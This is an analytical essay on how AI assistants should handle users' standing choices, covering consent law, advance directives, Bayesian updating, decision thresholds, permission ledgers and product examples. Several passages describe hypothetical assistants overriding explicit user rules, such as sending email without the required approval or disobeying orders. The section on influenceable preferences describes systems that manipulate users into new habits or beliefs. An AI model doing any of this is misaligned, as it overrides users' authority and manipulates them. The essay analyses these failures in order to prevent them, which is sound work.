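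Under these subscription rules, not using a service doesn't cancel it, so a subscriber who ignores a reminder keeps paying. The rules are meant to ensure that subscribers really agreed to the subscription, remember it, and can cancel it. The equivalent for an assistant would be an occasional notice that the briefing is still running, with a button to stop it.

In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that US law increasingly relies on consent, even as doubts about its moral force have grown because people often face large imbalances of power and information. A user who tapped "Allow" on a setup screen may have given legally valid consent while knowing very little about what it covered. This makes it more important that they can easily withdraw it.

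### Advance directives in dementia

The strongest philosophical case for an earlier decision concerns people who can no longer make a new one. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed music, painting, and peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagines that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He asks what doctors should do if she now had a life-threatening but treatable illness.

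Dworkin argues that they should follow Margo's directive. He says people have "experiential" interests in enjoying their lives and "critical" interests in living in a way they think is good. Margo's sandwiches serve her experiential interests, while her directive expressed a critical interest, her view of how her life as a whole should go. Dworkin thinks the right to autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by such views. Margo has lost that ability, so her earlier decision remains in force whatever she wants now.

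In a 1995 reply to Dworkin, Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much as he supposes about the overall shape of their lives. People who sign directives may also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can't revise the document. Dresser would protect the patient who exists now and is enjoying life.

Agnieszka Jaworska challenged a different step in 1999. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still *value* things, meaning they think something is good or right and don't merely want it. On her account, this gives them a kind of autonomy, even if they have lost any grasp of their life as a whole and need help to act on their values. Their present wishes would then carry authority of their own. Dresser's argument gives doctors a reason to treat Margo because treatment is good for her, whereas Jaworska's could give them a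 reason to treat a patient because the patient has chosen it.

Sun reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Sun argues that a patient who signed a directive refusing treatment but now wants it should be treated, because her objection to what others do to her body matters even if she can't make autonomous choices. This argument is persuasive when the patient resists or asks for help, but less so when she is content and expresses no view about treatment, as Margo might be.

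In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on the case of a doctor who had ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's on the basis of a directive she had written earlier. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and her family held her when she moved during the procedure. The court held that a doctor may follow such a directive when the patient can no longer express her will, provided that the directive covers that situation and the doctor meets the other legal requirements for euthanasia. The doctor may interpret the directive in light of what the patient intended and is not confined to its literal words.

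This legal system gives earlier decisions unusual power, but the patient's later behavior still matters under the court's ruling. If what she says or does shows that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the directive, the doctor can't rely on the directive. The ruling also permits doctors to act on a directive but doesn't require them to.

Dworkin's argument does not justify holding an ordinary user to an old subscription or rule. He gives Margo's directive priority because she can no longer make the kind of decision that could replace it. A user who ignores their briefing or asks for work messages at night can replace their earlier choice at any time, and Dworkin's theory would give that new decision priority.

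### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

Some people lose the ability to make certain decisions and then regain it. During a severe manic episode, a person with bipolar disorder may spend their savings and refuse treatment that they would want when well. In a self-binding directive, the person instructs clinicians in advance to treat them anyway.

Gergel and colleagues (2021) analyzed written answers about these directives from 565 people in Britain who reported a bipolar diagnosis. Eighty-two percent endorsed the idea, 12% rejected it and 7% were ambivalent. Of those in favor, 89% explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Those against it raised practical problems and possible violations of their rights, and objected that their thinking during an episode was still valid.

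The respondents volunteered for an online survey and were mostly white women, so the 82% may not hold for everyone with the diagnosis. They were also at least well enough to fill in a survey, and supporting a directive in principle is easier than being held to one. Still, they had a kind of knowledge that Dresser found missing in people who plan for dementia. Many had been through several episodes and could compare what they wanted during one with what they wanted afterwards. They could also revise a directive each time they recovered.

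Sun describes a similar case, in which someone tells their family to get them into a hospital if they ever become suicidal, and then pleads not to go when that happens. Sun agrees that the family should take them. But the family is still overriding a real objection, so Sun thinks it is fitting for them to feel guilty even though they did the right thing.

Like the survey's respondents, someone who keeps breaking a late-message rule can reconsider it when they are calm. But a self-binding directive relies on clinicians to judge whether the person is ill, usually within a legal system that lets patients challenge the decision. An assistant has no comparable way to establish that a user is unfit to decide, and breaking a rule is not evidence that they are. If a user wants an assistant to hold firm, the directive should define a trigger the assistant can check, such as the time or the amount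 of money, and not require it to judge the user's state of mind.

### Can behavior narrow a permission but not widen it?

These arguments and laws suggest that an assistant should let a user's behavior narrow its permissions but require an explicit decision to widen them. Sun's low bar for withdrawal supports the first part of this rule, and the GDPR's rule that inactivity is not consent supports the second.

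Another reason not to let behavior widen permissions is that the assistant and its provider control much of that behavior. They decide how often to ask, how to word the prompt and which button is easiest to press, and the provider may gain from broader access. If a hundred quick approvals could grant a new permission, a provider could obtain it by wearing people down.

| What the user does | What the assistant might conclude | Effect on what it may do | Is behavior enough? |
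|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps cancelling calendar searches | Stop reading the calendar | Narrower | Usually, if access is easy to restore |
| Approves every email | Send email without asking | Wider | No |
| Often asks for work messages at night | Deliver them automatically | Wider | No |
| Always skips the sports section | Leave sports out of the briefing | Slightly narrower | Yes, if the user can see the change |
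| Swipes away every medicine reminder | Stop reminding | Narrower | No |

"Narrower" should be defined by what the assistant may do afterwards, not by how many of the user's rules remain in force. Dropping the email rule leaves the user with one fewer rule, but it lets the assistant do more, because the rule was a protection. Under this definition, the asymmetry correctly keeps the rule in place.

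The asymmetry gives the wrong result for the medicine reminder. It would let the assistant stop the reminder, because stopping reduces what the assistant does, but the user may then miss a dose. The reminder protects the user through the assistant's action, whereas the email rule protects the user by restricting it. Sun's argument assumed that not acting is usually harmless, as when a hairdresser declines to cut someone's hair, but a nurse who stops bringing a patient's medicine can do harm. Insurance payments, backups and fraud alerts raise the same problem. Agreeing to provide such a service is closer to making a promise than to receiving a permission, and failing to thank someone for keeping a promise doesn't release them from it.

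The ban on widening also has difficult cases. The central idea of *Dissent-Sensitive Permissions* is that conventions and relationships sometimes make it permissible to touch someone until they object. People brush past each other on crowded streets without asking. Dougherty gives the milder example of a friend who borrows a pen that is lying around. An assistant probably has the same kind of permission to correct an obvious typo in a draft. But these permissions depend on a shared understanding of what is normal, and there is little yet about what an assistant may do with someone's mailbox or money.

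Behavior can also clarify what a permission meant from the start, which may look like widening it. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "share the notes with the team" and has always included a contractor when sharing them personally. An assistant that sends the contractor a copy is arguably following the original instruction. Under both Dougherty's account of scope and the official comment on commercial contracts, that history would count as evidence. The danger is that almost any expansion can be presented as an interpretation. A misreading does more harm when the material is more sensitive, so the assistant could rely on the user's past practice for meeting notes but ask before sharing salary details.

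Finally, an assistant may sometimes be justified in acting without permission. Dougherty allows that someone fleeing a violent mob may cross a neighbor's lawn against her wishes. Similarly, if a user's watch detects a hard fall and they don't respond, an assistant might be right to call for help even though they never authorized it to make calls. Their silence would be a sign that they may be hurt, not a form of consent, and the risk to their life would justify the call.

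## How can the two kinds of evidence be combined in one calculation?

The user who asked for the briefing never withdrew permission, so the assistant may keep sending it or stop. To decide, the assistant can use both the request and the unopened briefings to estimate the probability that the user still wants the briefing. It can then compare how bad it would be to send an unwanted briefing with how bad it would be to stop a wanted one.

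### Updating a belief about the user

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, give a clear statement of how the estimate should change. They treat what a user wants as a hidden state that can shift from one interaction to the next. The assistant never sees this state, only what the user says and does. Its belief is a probability for each possible state, which it revises after every observation:

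New belief in a state ∝ (probability of the observation in that state) × (sum, over all earlier states, of the probability of moving from the earlier state to this one × the old belief in the earlier state)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The assistant calculates the right-hand side for every state, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The first bracket accounts for what the user has just done, and the second allows for a change of mind since the last observation.

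Lu and colleagues use the formula to guide their system's design but never calculate the probabilities. The system writes its beliefs as sentences, each with its evidence, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. For a briefing, though, the probabilities are easy to calculate because there are only two states, wanted and not wanted.

Take a lighter reader than the one in the running example, someone who opens the briefing about twice a week. Suppose that:

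- The probability that they wanted the briefing at the start is 0.95, because they asked for it.
- If they want it, they open it on any given day with probability 0.30.
- If they don't want it, they still open it with probability 0.02, by accident or out of curiosity.

Leave out changes of mind for now, and assume that each day is independent of the others. The chance of ten unopened briefings in a row is 0.70¹⁰, or 0.0282, if the user wants the briefing, and 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817, if they don't. So:

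Probability wanted = (0.95 × 0.0282) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0282 + 0.05 × 0.817) ≈ 0.40

This calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1. Each day the user leaves the briefing unopened multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71, and each day the user opens it multiplies them by 0.30 ÷ 0.02, or 15. One opened briefing therefore cancels out about eight unopened ones.

Now suppose the user had asked for an alert about a rare event, which they would open on only 3% of days if they wanted it. Each day they don't open it multiplies the odds that they want it by 0.97 ÷ 0.98, which is almost 1.

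| Days in a row without an open | Probability the briefing is wanted | Probability the alert is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 35 | 0.0001 | 0.93 |

A single rule for every subscription, such as "stop after ten unopened days", would therefore be badly wrong for one of these two.

The starting value of 0.95 reflects the user's original request. If they had only tapped "yes" to a suggestion on a setup screen, 0.60 might be more realistic, and the same ten days would lower it to 0.05.

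The user's failure to cancel is very weak evidence that they still want the briefing. If people who no longer want it have the same 85% monthly chance of not cancelling as the newspaper subscribers Miller and colleagues studied, ten days without a cancellation raise the probability that the user still wants it only from 0.40 to 0.41.

### Shared causes and changes of mind

Ignoring changes of mind causes little error over ten days but a large error over several months. Suppose the user opened 20 briefings in April and then none for five weeks. Because each open multiplies the odds by 15, the simple calculation would still put the odds that they want the briefing at more than a billion billion to one. Hu and colleagues' television recommender had the same weakness, because it never reduced the weight of old viewing.

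The solution is to allow for a small chance each day that the user loses interest. If that chance is 1%, the probability that they want tomorrow's briefing cannot exceed 0.99, however many they opened in April. If the calculation starts from complete certainty, ten days of unopened briefings then lower the probability to 0.49. The 1% is a guess, but it matters because it implies that about a quarter of users lose interest within a month.

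Treating the days as independent causes the opposite error, because it makes a long run of unopened briefings look far more conclusive than it is. Some users read the headlines in the notification and never need to open the briefing. Suppose 5% of users are like this, 90% want the briefing and open it at the usual rate, and 5% don't want it. The probability that a user wants the briefing starts at 0.95, as before. After ten unopened days it is 0.65, compared with 0.40 when the days are treated as independent. After thirty-five days it is 0.67, compared with 0.0001.

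The headline readers make this difference because they are the only people who want the briefing and would leave it unopened for five weeks. Once the user is almost certainly either a headline reader or uninterested, further silence doesn't help distinguish the two. An assistant that didn't consider headline readers would be nearly certain that the user doesn't want the briefing, which is probably false. Waiting longer would not correct the mistake, but asking the user one question probably would.

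### Adding the costs of mistakes

To act on a probability, a program also needs a rule for turning it into a decision. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz worked out such a rule for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated from a message's text how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something, and could then go ahead, ask, or do nothing. The expected values of acting and not acting each form a straight line when plotted against this probability, and the best choice changes where the lines cross.

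The same method works for the briefing. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants it. Suppose we assign a loss of 5 to stopping the briefing when the user wants it, 1 to continuing it when the user doesn't, and 0.3 to asking, because asking interrupts the user. Only the ratios between these losses matter. Assume for now that the user always answers, and answers truthfully, so that asking leads to the right decision.

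| Action | Expected cost | Expected cost when *p* is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 × (1 − *p*) | 0.60 |
| Stop | 5 × *p* | 2.00 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Asking has a lower expected loss than continuing when 1 − *p* is more than 0.3, that is, when *p* is below 0.70. It has a lower expected loss than stopping when 5*p* is more than 0.3, that is, when *p* is above 0.06. So the assistant should continue when *p* is above 0.70, ask when it is between 0.06 and 0.70, and stop when it is below 0.06.

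In the simple version of the example, the assistant would ask after seven days of unopened briefings. If it hadn't asked, it would stop the briefing after seventeen days. With the rare-event alert, it would wait nearly seven months before asking.

The general rule is:

- Stop if *p* is below (cost of asking) ÷ (cost of a wrongful stop).
- Continue if *p* is above 1 − (cost of asking) ÷ (cost of a wrongful persistence).
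- Ask if *p* is in between.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) models when people ask clarifying questions. It explains this kind of rule through expected regret, the amount someone should expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. When *p* is 0.40, the best action without asking is to continue, with an expected loss of 0.60. Full information would remove that loss, so a question that adds a loss of 0.3 is worth asking.

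An assistant is equally uncertain at a *p* of 0.17 and at 0.83. But its expected regret is about 0.83 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, because wrongly stopping is five times as bad as wrongly persisting. An assistant that asked whenever it was unsure would ask in both cases, and the second question would waste the user's time.

#### How the costs change the decision

The cost figures are guesses, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change.

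| Costs | Stop below | Continue above |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| A wrongful stop costs 100 (a medicine reminder) | 0.003 | 0.70 |
| A wrongful stop costs 0.5 (the user can undo it with one tap) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A wrongful persistence costs 5 (a monthly payment) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Asking costs 1 (the user is in an important meeting) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the last row the assistant never asks, because a question that costs more than 0.83 is never worthwhile when the other costs are as in the example. Instead, the assistant continues if *p* is above one in six.

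With the same belief about the user, *p* = 0.40, the best action is to ask under the original losses, to stop if undoing is easy, and to continue if asking carries a large loss. A developer who improves the estimate of *p* but guesses the losses could still get most of the decisions wrong.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of comparison. It uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

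In simulated cooking tasks, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, as the one-tap undo in the table would suggest. The other methods they compared did not adapt this way.

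OpenAI's published rules for its models contain the same idea without the numbers. In the version reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. The rules recommend stating minor assumptions so the user can correct them, and taking more care over actions that are hard to reverse, such as a financial transaction.

#### Waiting is also an option

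The table of costs treats the decision as final, but an assistant that sends the briefing today can still stop next week. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision model in which the value of doing nothing now includes the chance to learn more and act later. This makes continuing the briefing somewhat more attractive than the simple rule implies, as long as another week is likely to bring useful evidence. Useful evidence is unlikely if the user may be reading only the headlines.

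Stopping a briefing is different because it also ends the supply of evidence. The user can't open a briefing that doesn't arrive, so the assistant sees the same silence whether stopping was right or wrong. Tang and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems that learn from feedback on their suggestions: when such a system stays silent, it never finds out whether the user needed help. The estimated harm of a wrongful stop should therefore include the time it might take anyone to notice. Tang and colleagues also show that a fixed probability threshold is generally not the best rule when other features of the decision vary, so a provider shouldn't adopt 0.70 for every kind of standing choice.

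#### If the user doesn't answer, or answers wrongly

The rule's fixed loss of 0.3 for asking depends on getting a truthful reply. Suppose half of users ignore the question, whether or not they want the briefing, and the assistant then falls back on its estimate. In that case, asking is worthwhile only when *p* is between 0.12 and 0.40. After ten unopened days, asking and continuing would be almost equally good.

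Wrong answers have a similar effect. Someone who likes to think of themselves as well informed may say they want to keep the briefing, and someone else may tap "stop" just to get rid of the question. If one answer in ten is wrong in each direction, the assistant should ask only between about 0.09 and 0.43.

Real replies are probably less convenient than either version assumes, because people who want the briefing only a little may not bother to answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found their assistant fairly robust to an inattentive user, but a language model played that user. They call testing with real people an important next step.

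### Treating instructions and actions as noisy choices

The probabilities of opening a briefing were simply assumed. Researchers in preference learning, who build systems that infer what people want, have a more general way to connect wants with behavior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat instructions, corrections and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options. People tend to choose the options that are better for them, but not every time:

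Probability of choosing an option = e^(β × value of that option) ÷ (sum of e^(β × value) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost never make a mistake.

Suppose a user sees two buttons, "keep" and "stop", and the right one is worth 1 more to them than the wrong one. The user is then e^β times as likely to press "stop" if they don't want the briefing as if they do.

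| β | How much more likely "stop" is if the briefing is unwanted | Probability wanted after "stop", starting from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.87 |
| 3 | 20 times | 0.49 |
| 5 | 148 times | 0.11 |

A small button that people often hit by accident would have a low β, and an instruction the user typed out and confirmed would have a high one. Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence by giving each kind its own β and multiplying the probabilities. This puts the user's explicit choices and later behavior on one scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the approach to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know what the person wants, an assumption that failed for the headline readers.

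One can also learn more from an instruction by considering what else the user could have done. In Jeon and colleagues' example, a robot told not to go into the water could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. In the same way, a user who says "ask me before sending email" could have said "never send email", so they presumably want some emails sent. Someone who mutes the briefing's notifications when they could have cancelled the briefing has also given some evidence that they still want it.

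#### Inertia doesn't look like noise

The formula accounts well for occasional slips but poorly for inertia. With two options, it always gives the better one a probability of at least one half. But Miller and colleagues estimate that only 15% of subscribers who would rather cancel do so in a given month. An assistant that treated every month as a choice between keeping and cancelling would have to conclude from such a low rate that these people prefer to keep paying.

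A better explanation is that in most months they made no choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from, the effect depends on the kind of mistake. In the worst case, the robot becomes more confident in the opposite of what the person wants. Einav and colleagues' attention model avoids the problem by including the probability that a subscriber reconsiders. An assistant could likewise include the probability that a user reconsidered before inferring anything from the user's silence.

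#### How much to trust each kind of evidence

Developers often use the same β for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether estimating a separate value for each kind works better. They had real or simulated people give feedback about a goal the researchers already knew, then estimated β from the mistakes. Robots that used these estimates learned preferences more accurately than robots that used a default value, especially when the feedback was poor.

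They also found that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. As the assumed β rises, the robot considers it exponentially less likely that a person with given preferences would make a particular mistake. If the person does make that mistake, the robot can end up rejecting their true preferences. If the assumed β is too low, the robot only learns more slowly. An assistant that is unsure how much a skipped briefing reveals about the user's preferences should therefore treat it as weak evidence.

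Ghosal and colleagues also found that when people act very unreliably, asking them to compare two options is more informative than watching them act. This is another reason to ask "keep or stop?" when a user's habits are erratic.

But people's mistakes are often systematic, as with temptation. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating such mistakes as random noise damages a robot's conclusions far more than the mistakes themselves do. One of its simulated people is short-sighted and walks toward a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one farther off. A robot that accounts for the short-sightedness can still work out what the person wants, while one that assumes random noise concludes that the large reward can't be worth much.

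That study assumed a fairly high β of 10. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β still helps when people have systematic biases, so part of the damage may come from excessive confidence. But lowering β only makes the assistant less confident in its inferences. To interpret a 10:30 p.m. request for work messages correctly, it would need a model in which temptation grows late in the evening.

### When does it help to override an order?

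If behavior can reveal that an instruction was a mistake, perhaps an assistant should sometimes disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this with a robot whose owner gives it an order at every step. The owner knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. An obedient robot follows the latest order. A second robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the owner wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate.

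They prove that if the second robot has a correct model of its owner and makes the best use of it, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot. The two do equally well only if the owner never makes a mistake. Someone who has ordered coffee without sugar fifty times and then presses the neighboring button has probably slipped, and a robot that remembers the fifty orders can serve the right coffee. The less reliable the owner is, the more the robot can eventually gain over the obedient one, although it learns more slowly because the orders are worse evidence.

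The result can reverse when the model of the owner is wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features the owner cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, since robots with those features were more obedient and still did better than they would have by always following orders. It is therefore safer to include a feature when developers aren't sure whether it matters to users.

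Suppose an assistant's model of the user covers how urgent a message is and who sent it, but not sleep. The model then can't represent any benefit of the rule "No work messages after 9 p.m.", so the rule looks like an error, and each late request only makes the assistant more confident that it is one.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. Almost any single order is consistent with some set of preferences, so a robot that has seen only one order and adopts the preferences that best fit it should nearly always agree with that order. If the robot often disagrees, its model is probably missing something. In their simulations, a robot obeyed its first ten orders while running this check, and kept obeying if the check failed. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

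An assistant could do something similar by following the user's standing choices for the first few weeks and recording how often its own estimate of the user's preferences explains those choices. But the theorems assume that the owner's preferences never change, so they don't show when an order from the spring is out of date. Their measure of the robot's performance also includes only results, so it gives no weight to the owner's right to decide.

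### Permission is not a probability

The calculation so far leaves out that right. In the button example, a user with a β of 1 pressed "stop", and the probability that they still wanted the briefing was 0.87. Under the cost rule, the assistant should keep sending it. But the user has withdrawn permission, so the assistant has to stop. It may ask whether they pressed the button by mistake.

The error is more dangerous when the calculation leads the assistant to do more. Suppose the email user has approved every email so far. A standard estimate of the chance that they will refuse the next one, after *n* approvals, is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If sending an email they would have refused does 20 units of harm and asking does 0.3, then asking is worthwhile until 20 ÷ (*n* + 2) falls below 0.3, which happens at the 65th approval. From then on, the assistant would send email without asking, although the user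 never changed their rule that it must ask first.

A higher cost would only postpone this. At a cost of 200, it would happen at the 665th approval.

Tang and colleagues solve this by keeping permissions out of the probabilities. Their assistant has a belief about what the user wants and a separate "permission ledger", which records what the user has authorized, for what purpose and until when. Ordinary behavior changes the belief, but only a verified act of giving, changing or withdrawing consent changes the ledger. The assistant rules out actions that aren't authorized in the ledger or that carry too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the expected values of the rest.

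With a ledger, the assistant would still have to ask even if 65 approvals made it very confident that the user would approve the next email. The ledger only rules actions out, so the user's behavior can further limit what the assistant does.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

The calculation also assumes that what the user wants does not depend on what the assistant does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine cases where it does. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food.

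Even if the assistant knew for certain what Alice wanted on both days, it would still have to decide whether to use her earlier or later judgment of how bad a mistake would be. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no course of action is best by the standards of every version of the person.

The assistant may also influence what the person comes to want. In another example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the first exposure is scored as −100 in the formal model. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he scores each exposure as +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the two later gains outweigh the first loss.

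Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have an incentive to keep him one and to pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The main alternatives differ in whose judgment they use.

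| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The assistant gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | The assistant can ignore any objection that the user later drops |
| The user at the start | The assistant gains by preventing a change of mind |
| The user as they would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help them change for the better, and may still influence them in unwanted ways |
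| Every version of the user | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable action |

Planning only a short way ahead isn't a reliable solution either. It removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but a system that plans only one step ahead will still show people clickbait, because its calculation leaves out the trust it loses later.

The same incentives could affect an assistant that tries to minimize the harm from mistakes in the briefing example. It could reduce wrongful persistence by dropping briefings that nobody wants, or by filling them with gossip until people open them again. The extra opens would raise the estimated probability that users want the briefing, whether or not they were glad to have read it. With the late-message rule, an assistant that showed work messages every night might create a habit so strong that the user no longer wanted the rule. Dropping it would then not count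 as a mistake by the user's new standards.

The assistant also needs to consider how much it caused the behavior it uses as evidence. If it began offering work messages at night in March, the user's habit of reading them in May is a poor reason to set aside a rule the user made in February.

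## Should the assistant continue, ask, pause or stop?

When an assistant doubts that the user still wants the news briefing, it can keep sending it, stop it or ask. It can also send the briefing once a week, pause it and explain how to restart it, or let it run out on a date the user knows about. These options differ in how easily the user can reverse them, how much attention they take, and what happens if the user never responds. The last difference matters because someone who has ignored thirty-five briefings may well ignore a question about them.

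| Action | Reversing it | Burden on the user | If the user never responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Easy for a briefing, impossible for a sent email | None at first | It runs indefinitely |
| Reduce frequency | Easy, if the user notices | Small | A smaller version runs indefinitely |
| Ask | Nothing to reverse | One decision | It depends on the fallback |
| Pause with notice | One tap, with the settings intact | Reading the notice | It stays off but ready to restart |
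| Let it expire | The user renews it or sets it up again | A renewal every time | It ends on the known date |
| Stop | The user has to notice and set it up again | None, until they miss it | It ends |

Before asking, the assistant needs to decide what it will do if it gets no answer. It can pause the briefing, because the user can easily restart it. It should keep a medicine reminder going. If it has asked whether to send an email, it must not send the email without an answer. The best fallback is the option that does the least harm if it is wrong, even when another option is more likely to be right.

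If the assistant sends the briefing only on Sundays, a user who wanted it daily loses six issues out of seven, and one who didn't want it still gets 52 a year. It is better to offer this compromise than to impose it quietly. It makes no sense for rare alerts such as flood warnings, because users who want them want every one.

Continuing can go wrong, even though it can seem safe because nothing changes. Illingworth (2026) gives an example in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*. He had told his AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and for months the tool left it out. He never saw an error message. Colleagues kept emailing him papers the tool should have found, and eventually he read its memory file and discovered his old rule.

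A user who no longer wants a morning briefing can skip or dismiss it, and the assistant can notice. An outdated filter may produce no such behavioral signal, because the user never sees what it removes. Filters therefore need an occasional review even when nothing seems wrong.

### How Chrome removes permissions

Google's Chrome browser ends some of a user's standing choices without asking first. In *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*, Agarwal explains that Chrome removes a website's permission to send notifications if the site sends many and the user hardly engages with them. Chrome notifies the user when it does this. The user can restore the permission through the Safety Check page or on the website itself, and can turn the feature off. Web apps the user has installed are exempt.

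The volume condition matters because people interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications, according to Agarwal, so a rule based on engagement alone could remove almost any site's permission. A site that sends tsunami warnings might go a year without a click, but it would probably send too few messages to lose its permission. Wrongly continuing also does more harm when volume is high, because the user is interrupted more often.

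Agarwal reports that Google's tests significantly reduced notifications with little change in total clicks, and that sites that sent fewer notifications got more clicks. He doesn't give figures for these results, the thresholds, or the number of people who restored a permission.

The result about clicks offers limited reassurance because Chrome chose sites that already got few clicks. Suppose people receive 9,000 notifications from noisy sites and click on three, and receive 1,000 from other sites and click on 60. Removing the noisy sites would cut notifications by 90% and clicks by only about 5%, even if many people had been reading the noisy sites' headlines without tapping them. The number of restored permissions would be better evidence of wrongful stops, though it would miss people who never saw the notice. Google could get a better estimate by asking a random sample of affected users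 whether they wanted the notifications back.

*The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reports a later and larger effect, with Google reducing notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day in 2026. That total also reflects other measures, including action against networks of scam sites, a one-tap unsubscribe button and a limit of 1,000 messages a minute for disruptive sites. It doesn't show how many notifications Chrome stopped because users ignored them, or how many of those the users still wanted.

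Chrome's notice, easy undo and opt-out would all suit an assistant. But many people allow a website's notifications with a hurried click, whereas the briefing user asked for the briefing in their own words, which is a reason for an assistant to notify them before pausing it as well as afterwards.

### Requests that expire

Another approach is to give a choice an end date from the start. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" that says what they want to see more or less of. At launch, the request changed their feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*. Meta's examples were short-lived wishes, such as seeing more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a TV show the user hasn't caught up on.

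9to5Mac reported that people could view and delete their Dear Algo requests, but that Meta didn't appear to be considering longer or permanent ones. According to Briefly's *Threads' new 'Dear Algo' feature lets you tell the algorithm*, people had to interact with the new content to keep seeing it. So a person's stated preference counted for three days, and after that their behavior decided what they kept seeing. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the settings on its platforms, now presents Dear Algo alongside a similar feature called "Your Algorithm". The entry describes both as ways to enter topics and gives no duration, so it is unclear whether the three-day limit still applies.

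This design works much better for "more" than for "less". Someone who asks for more posts about podcasts can keep them coming by tapping on them, but someone who asks for fewer posts about politics can't show that they still want this by interacting with posts they no longer see. When the request expires, the political posts return, and a few taps in a weak moment can bring back even more. Basing the feed on engagement after three days would defeat the purpose of a self-binding choice.

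A better version would let the user choose how long the request lasts, for example "until I've finished the series". Expiry also suits a permission the assistant needs for one job, such as reading a mailbox to find a lost receipt. Safeguards, however, should not expire by default. If "ask me before sending email" ran out after 90 days, the assistant could send email without asking because the user had forgotten to renew the instruction.

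Expiry dates also create work. A user with a dozen standing choices that each lasted 90 days would face about 49 renewals a year, or nearly one a week. Reviewing all twelve together every three months would mean only four interruptions a year. The review would also include old filters like Illingworth's, which the user might otherwise never notice.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect of their models

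Developers publish rules for how their models should handle such conflicts. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on context, including memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the changes, preferences that GPT infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. GPT also should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. Both rules closely fit the running cases.

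Under the first rule, a long run of approved emails can't cancel "ask me before sending email". Silently dropping the briefing is also hard to justify, because the user explicitly asked for it and the assistant has only inferred that they lost interest. OpenAI automatically pauses inactive scheduled tasks, which is easier to reconcile with this rule if users know about it in advance. Under the second rule, a request for work messages tonight doesn't change the rule for tomorrow.

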